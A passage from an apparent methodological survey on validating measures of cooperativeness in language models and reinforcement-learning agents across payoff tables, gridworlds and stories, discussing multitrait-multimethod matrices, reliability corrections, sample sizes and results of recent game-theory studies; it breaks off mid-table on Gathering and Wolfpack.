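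Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. Real tests often fail the third, and Campbell and Fiske thought this was probably the usual result in research on individual differences.

### Reading an invented matrix

The numbers below are invented for a hypothetical sample of thousands of unrelated models, large enough that sampling error can be ignored. C, R and I stand for cooperativeness, risk aversion and instruction-following, and the small letters m, g and s stand for matrix game, gridworld and story. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

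| | Cm | Rm | Im | Cg | Rg | Ig | Cs | Rs | Is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cm** | (.90) | | | | | | | | |
| **Rm** | .18 | (.85) | | | | | | | |
| **Im** | .31 | .18 | (.90) | | | | | | |
| **Cg** | **.20** | .02 | .28 | (.80) | | | | | |
| **Rg** | .02 | **.23** | .23 | .61 | (.75) | | | | |
| **Ig** | .06 | .02 | **.41** | .69 | .64 | (.85) | | | |
| **Cs** | **.60** | .06 | .18 | **.19** | .02 | .06 | (.80) | | |
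| **Rs** | .06 | **.53** | .06 | .02 | **.21** | .02 | .18 | (.75) | |
| **Is** | .19 | .06 | **.64** | .28 | .23 | **.41** | .30 | .18 | (.85) |

Results from the payoff table and the story support a cooperative disposition. The two cooperation scores correlate at 0.60. Either score correlates at most 0.19 with a different trait measured by the other method, and at most 0.31 with a different trait measured by the same method. The pattern among the traits also repeats across methods, with cooperativeness correlating most strongly with instruction-following in both the payoff table (0.31) and the story (0.30).

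The gridworld scores mainly reflect method variance. The gridworld cooperation score correlates at only 0.20 with cooperation in the payoff table and 0.19 with cooperation in the story, but at 0.61 and 0.69 with the other two gridworld scores. It even correlates more strongly with instruction-following in the payoff table (0.28) than with cooperation there. This is probably because all three gridworld tests depend on navigating the map, and models that navigate well also tend to follow instructions well.

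The correlation for cooperativeness drops from 0.60 between table and story to 0.20 and 0.19 with the gridworld. Risk aversion drops in the same way, from 0.53 to 0.23 and 0.21, so the problem is with the gridworld tests in general and is little evidence about cooperation. A researcher who had measured only cooperativeness could not have seen this, and might have concluded that models cooperate in words and stop cooperating when they have to act.

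Campbell and Fiske gauge method variance by comparing how strongly two traits correlate when measured by the same method and by different methods. Cooperativeness and risk aversion correlate at 0.61 when both scores come from the gridworld, but at 0.02 when the risk score comes from the payoff table instead. The drop is smaller for the payoff table, from 0.18 when both scores come from it to 0.06 when the risk score comes from the story.

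The payoff table and the story aren't fully independent methods, since a language model reads both as text. Any method variance they share would raise all the correlations between them, including the 0.60. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend checking how much higher the same-trait correlations are than the others. Here they are much higher, so shared reliance on text can't explain much of the agreement.

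Real data are rarely this tidy. In one of the better correlation matrices that Campbell and Fiske found, psychology students rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. For the four traits with the best results, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at between 0.31 and 0.46. A correlation of 0.4 between cooperation scores in a matrix game and a gridworld would therefore be respectable. Even a good correlation matrix only separates cooperativeness from the other traits in the study. If general ability drives all the cooperation scores, researchers can only detect this by measuring general ability too.

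### Correcting for unreliable scores

Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. A model that cooperates in seven rounds today and five tomorrow may have the same disposition on both days. The standard correction, which goes back to Spearman in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

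Suppose cooperation scores from a payoff table and a gridworld correlate at 0.42, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.42/√(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.61. This estimates how strongly the scores would correlate if researchers could repeat both tests until the noise averaged out.

The correction is unstable when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation with values typical of self-control tests. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though the true correlation was 0.80 and no correlation can exceed 1.

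The reliabilities are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a formula that takes this into account. If s is the standard error of the observed correlation r, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then the squared standard error of the corrected correlation is

s²/(r₁r₂) + r²/(4r₁r₂) × (s₁²/r₁² + s₂²/r₂²).

With 25 models, the observed correlation of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.17. Correcting for unreliability raises the estimate to 0.61 but doesn't make it any more certain. If the reliabilities have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.10, the corrected correlation has a standard error of about 0.25 and a 95% interval from about 0.12 to beyond 1.

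The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. With the temperature set to zero, a language model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so repeated runs hardly differ and reliability looks almost perfect. Rewording the prompt might still change the score a lot. To correct for that variation, a researcher has to vary the wording between runs.

Correcting for unreliability does not remove method variance, because method variance repeats from run to run. In the invented matrix, the gridworld cooperation score is quite reliable, at 0.80, so the correction raises its correlation with the payoff-table score only from 0.20 to 0.24.

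Reliability can also be low because nearly every model cooperates in nearly every story, and more runs won't easily fix that. Such stories are good evidence that models cooperate, but they can't be used to rank the models. *The reliability paradox* describes a similar problem in cognitive psychology, where tasks that produce robust effects often fail to produce reliable differences between people. The remedy is to use harder dilemmas, where the incentive to defect is strong enough that some models defect.

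### What a factor model adds

A factor model treats each score as a sum of unobserved parts:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

If all the variables have a variance of 1 and the trait and the method are unrelated, a² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait, and b² is the share that comes from the method. The invented matrix follows from a model of this kind, in which cooperativeness accounts for 64% of the variance of the payoff-table score and the method for 12%. For the gridworld score, cooperativeness accounts for only 6% and the method for 64%.

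A factor model gives these shares, uses all 36 correlations at once and accounts for noise, but it doesn't show what the factors represent. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for about 21.5% and the subject for about 11.5%. The general factor might have been practical experience in industry or skill at taking multiple-choice tests. A general factor in cooperation scores would be just as ambiguous.

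These models are also hard to fit. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, discuss the version that gives every trait and method its own factor and lets traits correlate with each other, and methods likewise. It often fails to reach a solution, or returns impossible ones such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Marsh and colleagues instead measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimate correlations free of measurement error, and test Campbell and Fiske's criteria statistically. They demonstrated this on data from 18,047 students, but with a few dozen language models, it's safer to start with the matrix itself.

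Marsh and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't always treat the method as a nuisance, and this applies to gridworlds. A company that wants a model to run errands in a simulated or real building needs to know whether the model can carry out a cooperative plan, even if a psychologist would count that ability as method variance.

### Models, checkpoints, personas or seeds

In psychology, each row of data represents a person. Researchers studying AI systems have to decide what each row represents instead, and their choice affects which question they can answer.

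The most natural unit of analysis is the model. A buyer can use a correlation across models to check whether those that cooperate more in a payoff table also cooperate more in a gridworld. But there are few models, and many belong to the same family. Models in a family share training data and post-training methods, so if one cooperates more than average, the others probably do too. If models in the same family scored identically, 24 models from six families would provide no more information than six models, one from each family.

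Two papers check how much their results depend on which model families or developers are included. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers 53 models from 31 families, uses a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families at random and recomputes the correlations to show how much they vary. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) repeated the analysis with each developer's models left out in turn. Most of the questionnaire's structure stayed similar, but the factor for verbosity changed a lot without OpenAI's four models.

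Researchers could also test checkpoints, the versions of one model that a developer saves during training. This would show whether training that raises cooperation in the payoff table also raises it in the gridworld. But successive checkpoints are even more alike than models from the same family, and even a hundred checkpoints from one training run would provide evidence about only that run.

With prompted personas, a single model can supply as many subjects as a researcher wants. In an early multitrait-multimethod study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the possible answers to make 1,250 profiles per model. Under each profile, the model answered two questionnaires about the same five personality traits. Scores for the same trait on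 the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average in GPT-4o, but close to zero in the Llama 2 models without instruction training.

The 0.90 means that a profile that raised GPT-4o's extraversion on one questionnaire also raised it on the other. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more extraverted than other models. Both methods were also questionnaires, so comparing them is closer to a reliability check than comparing a payoff table with a gridworld would be. Personas that mention cooperation would make the results even harder to interpret, because a model told to be selfish may defect at all three levels simply by following instructions, which would produce very high correlations between levels.

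Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, found that changing the temperature or the random seed produced too little variation between runs of four older models. They gave each run a random first question with a random answer, then had the model answer the rest with its earlier answers in view. The runs varied more, but some of the agreement between answers may come from the model staying consistent with its earlier ones.

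Researchers often train the same reinforcement-learning algorithm several times from different random seeds. But an agent trained on the payoff table with seed 7 has no more in common with a gridworld agent trained with seed 7 than with one trained with seed 8, so correlating the two sets of scores across seeds would be meaningless. The subjects have to be algorithms or settings, such as how much an agent values future rewards, and the seeds serve as repeated measurements.

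### How many models are enough?

A standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to transform it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent subjects. If r = 0.5 across 25 models, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.21, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.13 to 0.97. Transforming back gives a correlation between about 0.13 and 0.75.

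If a study of six models finds a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.93. The study therefore can't rule out that the tests agree almost perfectly, or that they tend to rank models in opposite orders. Running each model a thousand times wouldn't help much, because it would make each score more precise without adding more models.

Comparing correlations takes even more data. In the invented matrix, the correlation of 0.60 between cooperativeness in the payoff table and in the story has to exceed the correlation of 0.31 between cooperativeness and instruction-following, both measured with the payoff table. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 would be 0.27 to 0.80, which includes 0.31.

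Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. Even then, an observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.61. These figures assume the models are independent, so a study with many related models would need more.

### What studies of other traits have found

No study has yet filled in such a matrix for cooperation, but related work on other traits suggests that strong method variance is likely. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examined why some pairs of benchmarks rank models more similarly than others, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. It sorted the tests into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a label, and free answers scored by another language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept,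 with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer tests of refusal.

In the same study, the accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, so it seems to measure the wrong trait. Many BBQ questions describe a situation and ask something that the description doesn't answer, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice. A model could likewise fail a cooperation test because the story's incentives are hard to work out. All of the benchmarks used a single exchange, so the study is only indirect evidence about gridworlds and repeated games.

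*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix in which the methods are a direct question, a paraphrase and a translation. This would be a useful check on the effect of wording, but all three methods would have the same level of abstraction.

Contreras compared language models' self-reports with their behaviour. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each completed a questionnaire on five traits 30 times. Its 300 questions were about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests. The models also replied to 20 open-ended prompts, and people rated a sample of these replies for the same traits. The questionnaire scores were very reliable, but their correlation with the human ratings averaged only 0.09 across the traits.

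Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between human ratings and the models' own descriptions. Correcting for reliability raised this to 0.71, mostly because the human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. The 0.71 is weak evidence, since the interval around the uncorrected value ran from −0.18 to 0.70. The result for caution is more informative because human raters were most consistent on that trait, and their ratings still correlated with the models' descriptions at −0.14.

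Direct questions about a tendency ranked the models quite differently from short scenarios about the same tendency, with an average correlation of −0.07. When language models rated how responsive the replies were, their ratings correlated at 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions, while human ratings correlated at only 0.18. Two measures that rely on language models can therefore agree with each other more than with people. A cooperation study that uses a language model to score its stories should check a sample of the scores against human judgments.

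The closest existing parallel to a comparison across levels is a study of risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks: steering a drone across a 10-by-20 gridworld with hidden wind, judging how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money among investments of different riskiness. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decisions into five categories from cautious to aggressive. They then estimated how aggressively each model acted at a given level of perceived danger, which distinguishes models that accept high risk from models that underestimate it.

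The triage and investment tasks ranked the six models identically (Kendall's tau = 1.00), but each correlated at only 0.33 with navigation. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of models. Of the 15 pairs, navigation put ten in the same order as the other two tasks and five in the opposite order, so tau is (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. All five reversals involved Grok 4, which was the most aggressive model in navigation and the most cautious in the other two tasks. All three tasks ranked the other five models identically.

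Dropping a model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but a perfect match is still unlikely by chance. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, only 26 (about 4%) match a given order perfectly if we can remove any one model. Grok 4's decisions were also less consistent overall than the other models', which is a reason to trust its scores less. But Qwen3-Max was kept, even though its danger ratings in navigation varied more than Grok 4's. Excluding Grok 4 would be more convincing if Sun and colleagues had set a rule for it beforehand. The reversal is also the most important result for anyone who plans to use Grok 4.

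The navigation scores may also reflect skill. Sun and colleagues counted a model as cautious if it often moved up or down to correct for the wind instead of moving towards the goal. A model that steered badly might make many such moves without being cautious. Sun and colleagues could have separated caution from poor steering by measuring a second trait in all three tasks, but they measured only risk attitude. Their results are still direct evidence that risk attitude can carry over from a gridworld to language tasks in most of a small group of models, though they don't show that cooperativeness does.

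### A protocol for cooperation

A study that applied all this to cooperation could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the models.** Test about 50, with as few siblings as possible. Write down in advance when to exclude one, for example if more than 10% of its answers are unusable at any level. Contreras set limits of this kind before collecting data, and no model exceeded them.
2. **Match the payoffs.** Use R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 at every level, in the same units. In the gridworld, start agents with empty inventories and keep both colours of token in supply. Include comprehension questions about the payoffs at every level.
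3. **Fix the partners.** If each model plays against a copy of itself, its score depends on its partner's habits as well as its own. A scripted partner avoids this. It could cooperate at first and then copy the model's previous choice, by collecting tokens of the right colour in the gridworld and by sending prewritten messages in the story. Models shouldn't know which round is the last.
4. **Measure the other traits at every level.** In the gridworld, one of the instructions should be to fetch three green tokens and bring them to the partner. A model that can do this when told, but doesn't do it in the dilemma, is able to cooperate and chooses not to.
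5. **Score choices by rule.** The story can end with a choice between keeping to the quota and pumping freely, so that nobody has to interpret a vague promise.
6. **Repeat the runs with different wording.** If a single run has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten comparable runs has a reliability of about 0.81. Twenty runs of nine tests on 50 models make 9,000 runs, 3,000 of them in the gridworld.
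7. **Register a prediction.** It could say that cooperation in the payoff table and in the gridworld will correlate at 0.4 or more, and that this correlation will be higher than those between cooperation and the other two traits within the gridworld. A separate prediction could say that raising the temptation from 4 to 5 will lower cooperation at all three levels.

The researchers should also register that they will calculate the intervals by resampling whole families, and what they will conclude if only part of the prediction comes true. Suppose the cooperation scores correlate at 0.45 between payoff table and gridworld, but cooperation and instruction-following correlate at 0.60 within the gridworld. Then only the first half of the prediction has come true, and the gridworld needs a better test of cooperativeness before anyone uses it to rank models.

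## How well do cooperation measures agree within a single level?

A study of 50 models that compares one payoff table with one gridworld treats that table as representative of all matrix games. This makes sense only if models that cooperate in one matrix game also tend to cooperate in others. If they don't, there is little reason to expect cooperation in a matrix game to predict cooperation in a gridworld, which adds a map, a moving partner and a much longer series of actions.

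In a simple factor model, the correlation between two matrix games limits how well a gridworld can correlate with either. Suppose the two games correlate at 0.4 only because both measure the same tendency to cooperate, and measure it equally well. Each game then correlates with that tendency at √0.4, or about 0.63. A gridworld that measured the tendency perfectly would also correlate with either game at 0.63, and one that measured it only as well as the games do would correlate with them at 0.4. A gridworld could correlate more strongly than this if it shared something else with one of the games. For example, a gridworld Prisoner's Dilemma could correlate more strongly with a matrix Prisoner's Dilemma than two different matrix games correlate with each other.

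### How consistent people are

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, collected thousands of game decisions from more than 1,400 people. People who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games too. The correlations were about as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. Cooperation didn't correlate with punishing people who broke a norm or with being uncompetitive, so the results support discriminant as well as convergent validity. Samples totaling more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States also showed cooperation that was stable across settings and over time.

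Other results are less encouraging. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011), Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had the same people play four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moved first. They used some of the games to estimate how much each person disliked unequal outcomes, then used those estimates to predict choices in the others. The predictions worked fairly well for the group but less well for individuals. This can easily happen because if half the players cooperate in each of two games, the averages match even when a different half cooperates each time.

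*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared people's choices in laboratory games with their behaviour in the field and their reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both poorly, although several other studies have found links between game play and real-world helping. So even for people, agreement among games doesn't guarantee that the games agree with behaviour outside them.

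People can also behave consistently even when their cooperation rates vary between games. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) sorted players by their choices across four kinds of two-player game. Nearly everyone fitted one of a few types, including optimists and pessimists.

A low correlation between two matrix games is poor evidence against stable dispositions unless players have the same reasons to defect in both. With the Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier, a player can guarantee at least 1 point by cooperating in Chicken or by defecting in the Stag Hunt, so a pessimist who guards against the worst outcome makes those choices. An optimist who aims for the 4 points defects in Chicken and cooperates in the Stag Hunt. In a population of these two types, cooperation in the two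 games would correlate at −1, even though every player follows a fixed rule.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso's data on 25 language models and 38 games could be used to answer the same question for AI. Ten of the games count as tests of cooperation: four Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games in which players contribute to a common pot, and three others about shared resources or costs. But Affonso combines the ten into one cooperation rate per model and doesn't report how the models' rates correlate between games.

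The closest substitute is a principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of scores that rise and fall together across models. The first component accounts for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%. If each model had a score on all five of Affonso's metrics for all 38 games, or 190 scores in total, the first component would account for roughly 8% of the variance in pure noise. So the 24.8% probably reflects a real pattern, but one that may have little to do with cooperation.

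The five metrics are entropy (how varied a model's choices are), consistency, the first-round rate, the shift at the end of the game, and the "dominant rate". A model that always cooperates and one that always defects score the same on three of the five metrics, with zero entropy, perfect consistency and no shift at the end. Several metrics also overlap by construction, since steady play means low entropy, and this makes the first component larger. The analysis also covers auctions and guessing games. Affonso labels the first component "overall behavioural intensity", which fits the metrics better than cooperativeness would.

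Affonso reports scores for a related trait, trust, using games in which one player sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to return. GPT-5 Nano has the lowest trust score (0.03) and the lowest cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest trust score (0.66) and cooperates 70% of the time. Affonso calls this a parallel pattern.

However, whether trust and cooperation seem to agree depends on one of the study's 25 models, Llama 3.3 70B. Across the averages for the seven developers, the two measures correlate at only about 0.09. Removing Llama, Meta's only model in the study, raises the correlation to 0.79, because Llama scores high on trust (0.59) and low on cooperation (20%). Neither correlation is a good estimate for models in general, since averaging also removes the differences among each developer's models.

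The cooperation rates are also harder to compare because the models played against different partners. The nine frontier models played only against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, usually facing each strategy once per game. The other 16 models also played against each other, and some of them defected almost all the time. Affonso's data on how models respond to the previous round make it possible to estimate how much the partner affects a model's cooperation rate.

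| | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Share of rounds following a partner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

With these partners, Opus cooperates in about 68% of rounds after the first and Haiku in about 37%. If both had faced a cooperative partner half the time, the figures would be about 49% and 37%, and the gap would shrink from 32 points to 12. The 12-point gap may understate the real difference, because Opus earns some of its partners' cooperation by cooperating itself. Even so, Affonso attributes the gap to more capable models being more cooperative, when much of it may come from their partners. GPT-5 Nano would look uncooperative with any mix of partners.

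### One game in different units

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* comes closer to testing whether measures agree across payoff tables. Six models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, without changing the game's incentives, and wrote the prompts in five languages.

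| Cooperation rate | Payoffs × 0.01 | Payoffs × 1 | Payoffs × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1% | 63.5% | 57.7% |

Multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 hardly changes how the models rank on cooperation, and the new scores correlate with the original ones at 0.92. Dividing the payoffs by 100 instead lowers the correlation to 0.19, almost entirely because Grok goes from most to least cooperative. Without Grok, it would be 0.88.

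The researchers averaged cooperation for each combination of model, language and payoff scale, which gave 300 averages, and then broke down the variance in those averages. With all six models included, model identity explained 44.8% of the variance. Differences in how models reacted to the payoff scale explained another 19.1%, and differences in how they reacted to the language explained 18.0%. Payoff scale on its own explained only 4.3%, because it moved the models in different directions. The main text leaves out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a preview version that others might not be able to test again. The corresponding shares for the remaining five models are similar (45.4%, 17.9% and 17.0%).

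These shares aren't correlations, and they depend on how many languages and scales the study includes. Treating both as random samples of possible versions, we can use the study's figures to estimate how well a model's score in one version predicts its score in another. The variance between models within a version breaks down approximately as follows:

- stable differences between models: 0.0166
- differences that depend on the language: 0.0092
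- differences that depend on the payoff scale: 0.0080
- everything else: 0.0057

The expected correlation between two versions that differ in both language and scale is the stable part of the variance divided by the total, 0.0166/0.0395, or about 0.42. If only the scale changes, differences due to language carry over too, and the estimate rises to 0.65. Six models, two of them from one family, are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The estimates suggest, though, that model identity can be the largest source of variance even when two versions of the same game agree only moderately.

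Some of the variation comes from the prompts. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward, so wording may explain part of the difference between languages. The prompts also described a criminal interrogation and told each player that it was cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated 43.5% of the time overall, but only 7% when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. The researchers think it may have understood "cooperative" as helping the interrogator rather than the other suspect.

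### Models that differ only after a defection

A cooperation rate can also hide differences between models because they cooperate too often. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each model each question 50 times. Four models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 of 50 times. All five always cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated.

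The models differed most after a round in which they had defected against a cooperator. Claude Sonnet 4 then returned to cooperation all 50 times, Llama 3.3 70B 49 times, GPT-5 27 times, Gemini once and GPT-4o never. This situation rarely arises when the models play each other. When Pal and colleagues had them play actual games of at least ten rounds, all five cooperated in every round, so they had the same average cooperation rate of 100% despite their quite different strategies.

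Such a ceiling effect hides which models are more cooperative. Scripted partners that sometimes defect would reveal more. Reporting how often a model cooperates after each outcome, as Pal and colleagues do, would also help, because a model that forgives defection and one that keeps retaliating look identical until someone defects.

Llama's cooperation rates differed widely between two experiments. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it cooperated in 99 of the 100 trials where its partner had just cooperated. In Affonso's data, it cooperated in 14% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 22% of rounds after its partner defected. Affonso's figures combine ten cooperation games in which the model saw the whole history, while Pal and colleagues used one game and showed the model only the previous round.

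The labels may matter too. In Pal and colleagues' main prompt, L was always the cooperative option and came first, so a model biased towards L or towards the first option would look cooperative. Affonso randomised the labels and the order of the options. But according to Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation could change from round to round, which would make a history of moves recorded as letters hard to follow. Without further tests, we can't tell whether either figure describes Llama's disposition.

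Pal and colleagues also tested whether cooperation responds to incentives. They raised the cost of cooperating step by step, and separately raised the chance that the game would end after each round. Both changes make cooperation harder to sustain, so a model that responds to incentives should cooperate less under each.

GPT-5 did so. Gemini also became less cooperative as the game grew shorter, and switched to a less forgiving strategy when the cost of cooperating was high. Claude ignored the chance that the game would end, even at 50%, and kept the same strategy until the cost was so high that cooperating no longer benefited the pair. GPT-4o became less forgiving at high costs but did not respond consistently to the chance of the game ending. Whether a model appears to respond to incentives can therefore depend on which incentive is changed, even within one game.

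### Two versions of the centipede game

Model identity matters more in some other results. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever stops gets 75% of it. Player A can stop at once for 30 points. If A passes and B stops, A gets only 20, but if both keep passing, both can end up with much more. If nobody ever stops, the players get nothing in one version of the game and split the final pot equally in the other.

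The model mattered more than the game version or prompt type. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 stopped at almost every opportunity in both versions. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version that ended in an equal split. In the version that ended with nothing, it became likely to stop only in the second half of the game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from the third decision onwards.

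The two games are closely related, and some of the agreement between them is not reassuring. The prospect of an equal split makes people more cooperative, but it left most of the models' choices unchanged. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed the game's comprehension test less than 23% of the time, while most of the others passed more than 97% of the time. A model that misunderstands both versions in the same way can produce very similar scores.

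The agreement disappeared when Saponara and colleagues gave the models a different kind of test, a standard measure of social value orientation (how much someone cares about others' outcomes relative to their own). The test asks for six choices about how to divide points between oneself and another person. In the human data, people with more prosocial scores cooperated more in the centipede game, but the models' scores showed no link with their normal play.

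The questionnaire gave unstable results for some models. Several scores shifted when the options were listed in the opposite order, and GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself but prosocial when it predicted what a human participant would choose. The lack of a link might therefore be due to the questionnaire rather than to the absence of a cooperative disposition.

However, when Saponara and colleagues gave models the answers of a prosocial person and told them to act accordingly, the models generally passed more often. This shows that models can connect the answers to behavior and play a cooperative person, which is different from having a stable tendency of their own.

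### When almost every model defects

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a floor effect. It tested six model configurations in one-shot versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and a traveler's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the lower one earns a bonus. The five recent configurations, including those without reasoning, almost always defected, most often 100% of the time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

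Scores this low create a floor effect. If every model scores zero on a test, its correlation with any other test is undefined because the scores don't vary. If the scores are close to zero, sampling error can account for most of the differences between models. Suppose the models' true cooperation rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With 50 plays per model, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the reliability is only about 0.2. If the average were 40% and the standard deviation 20 points, the same 50 plays would give a reliability of about 0.89.

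A single unusual model can also produce a misleadingly high correlation. If five models score 0% in both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, and GPT-4o scores 50% in both, the correlation is 1. This comes entirely from the difference between GPT-4o and the other five, so we can't tell from it whether the two tests would rank those five the same way.

The models earned higher payoffs when they played repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs so that 0 was the result if everyone defected and 1 if everyone cooperated. The average rose from 0.07 in one-shot games to 0.59 when the same partners had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model in one-shot play, had the lowest average payoff in the repeated games. Because payoffs don't measure how often a model cooperated, GPT-4o may have cooperated with the wrong partners rather than too little.

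The models also cooperated more in some repeated games than in others. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. All the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it is common in their training data. Results from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore overstate how cooperative a model is in less familiar games.

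### Why other studies find large differences

The mass defection in *CoopEval* seems inconsistent with Affonso's rates of 1.5% to 71.5% and with the nearly perfect first-round cooperation in Pal and colleagues' experiment. The studies tested different models, but two features of the tests probably explain much of the difference.

One difference between measures is whether the same players meet more than once. When they do, models can differ in whether they start by cooperating, whether they forgive or retaliate, and whether they stop cooperating near a known end of the game. A single choice can't show these differences.

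The prompts also differed in how they described the goal. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues said only that the final reward was the total number of points, and the models cooperated almost unanimously. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always, even though the game was still repeated. Llama cooperated until the partner defected, and GPT-5 still cooperated under some conditions.

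The players in the payoff-scaling study also had instructions to minimise their own penalties, but their cooperation rates still varied widely. A selfish goal therefore doesn't always reduce every model's cooperation to near zero. Cooperation rates can vary least when models have a selfish goal and play only a single round.

Researchers comparing levels therefore need to run pilot tests before choosing the dilemma. If nearly all models defect in both a one-shot matrix game and its gridworld version, the two tests agree on the cooperation rate, but adding more models that almost always defect would not show whether the two levels rank models alike.

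## Do learning methods that produce cooperation in matrix games also produce it in gridworlds?

A reinforcement-learning agent trained on a matrix game can't play in a gridworld, or vice versa, so studies that cover both usually compare learning methods, not individual agents. If several methods rank in the same order for cooperation in both settings, we can use a method's matrix-game results to predict how cooperative its gridworld agents will be. But the rankings don't show whether any individual agent has a disposition that carries over, because no agent was tested in both.

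The learning method often changes along with the environment. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several methods in both matrix games and a gridworld. One of them, M-FOS, receives both players' policies in matrix games but only the game state and the rewards in the gridworld. If results differ between the two environments, changes like this may be the reason.

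### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Gathering and Wolfpack, each learning only from its own rewards. In Gathering, an apple is worth 1 point, and agents can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to get the apples without competition. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often on maps where apples regrew slowly and hits removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early, and further training almost always increased the firing rate if it changed it at all.

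In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose when they increased the bonus for hunting together or the distance at which a partner still counted as present.

So far the agents responded to incentives as one would expect. Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
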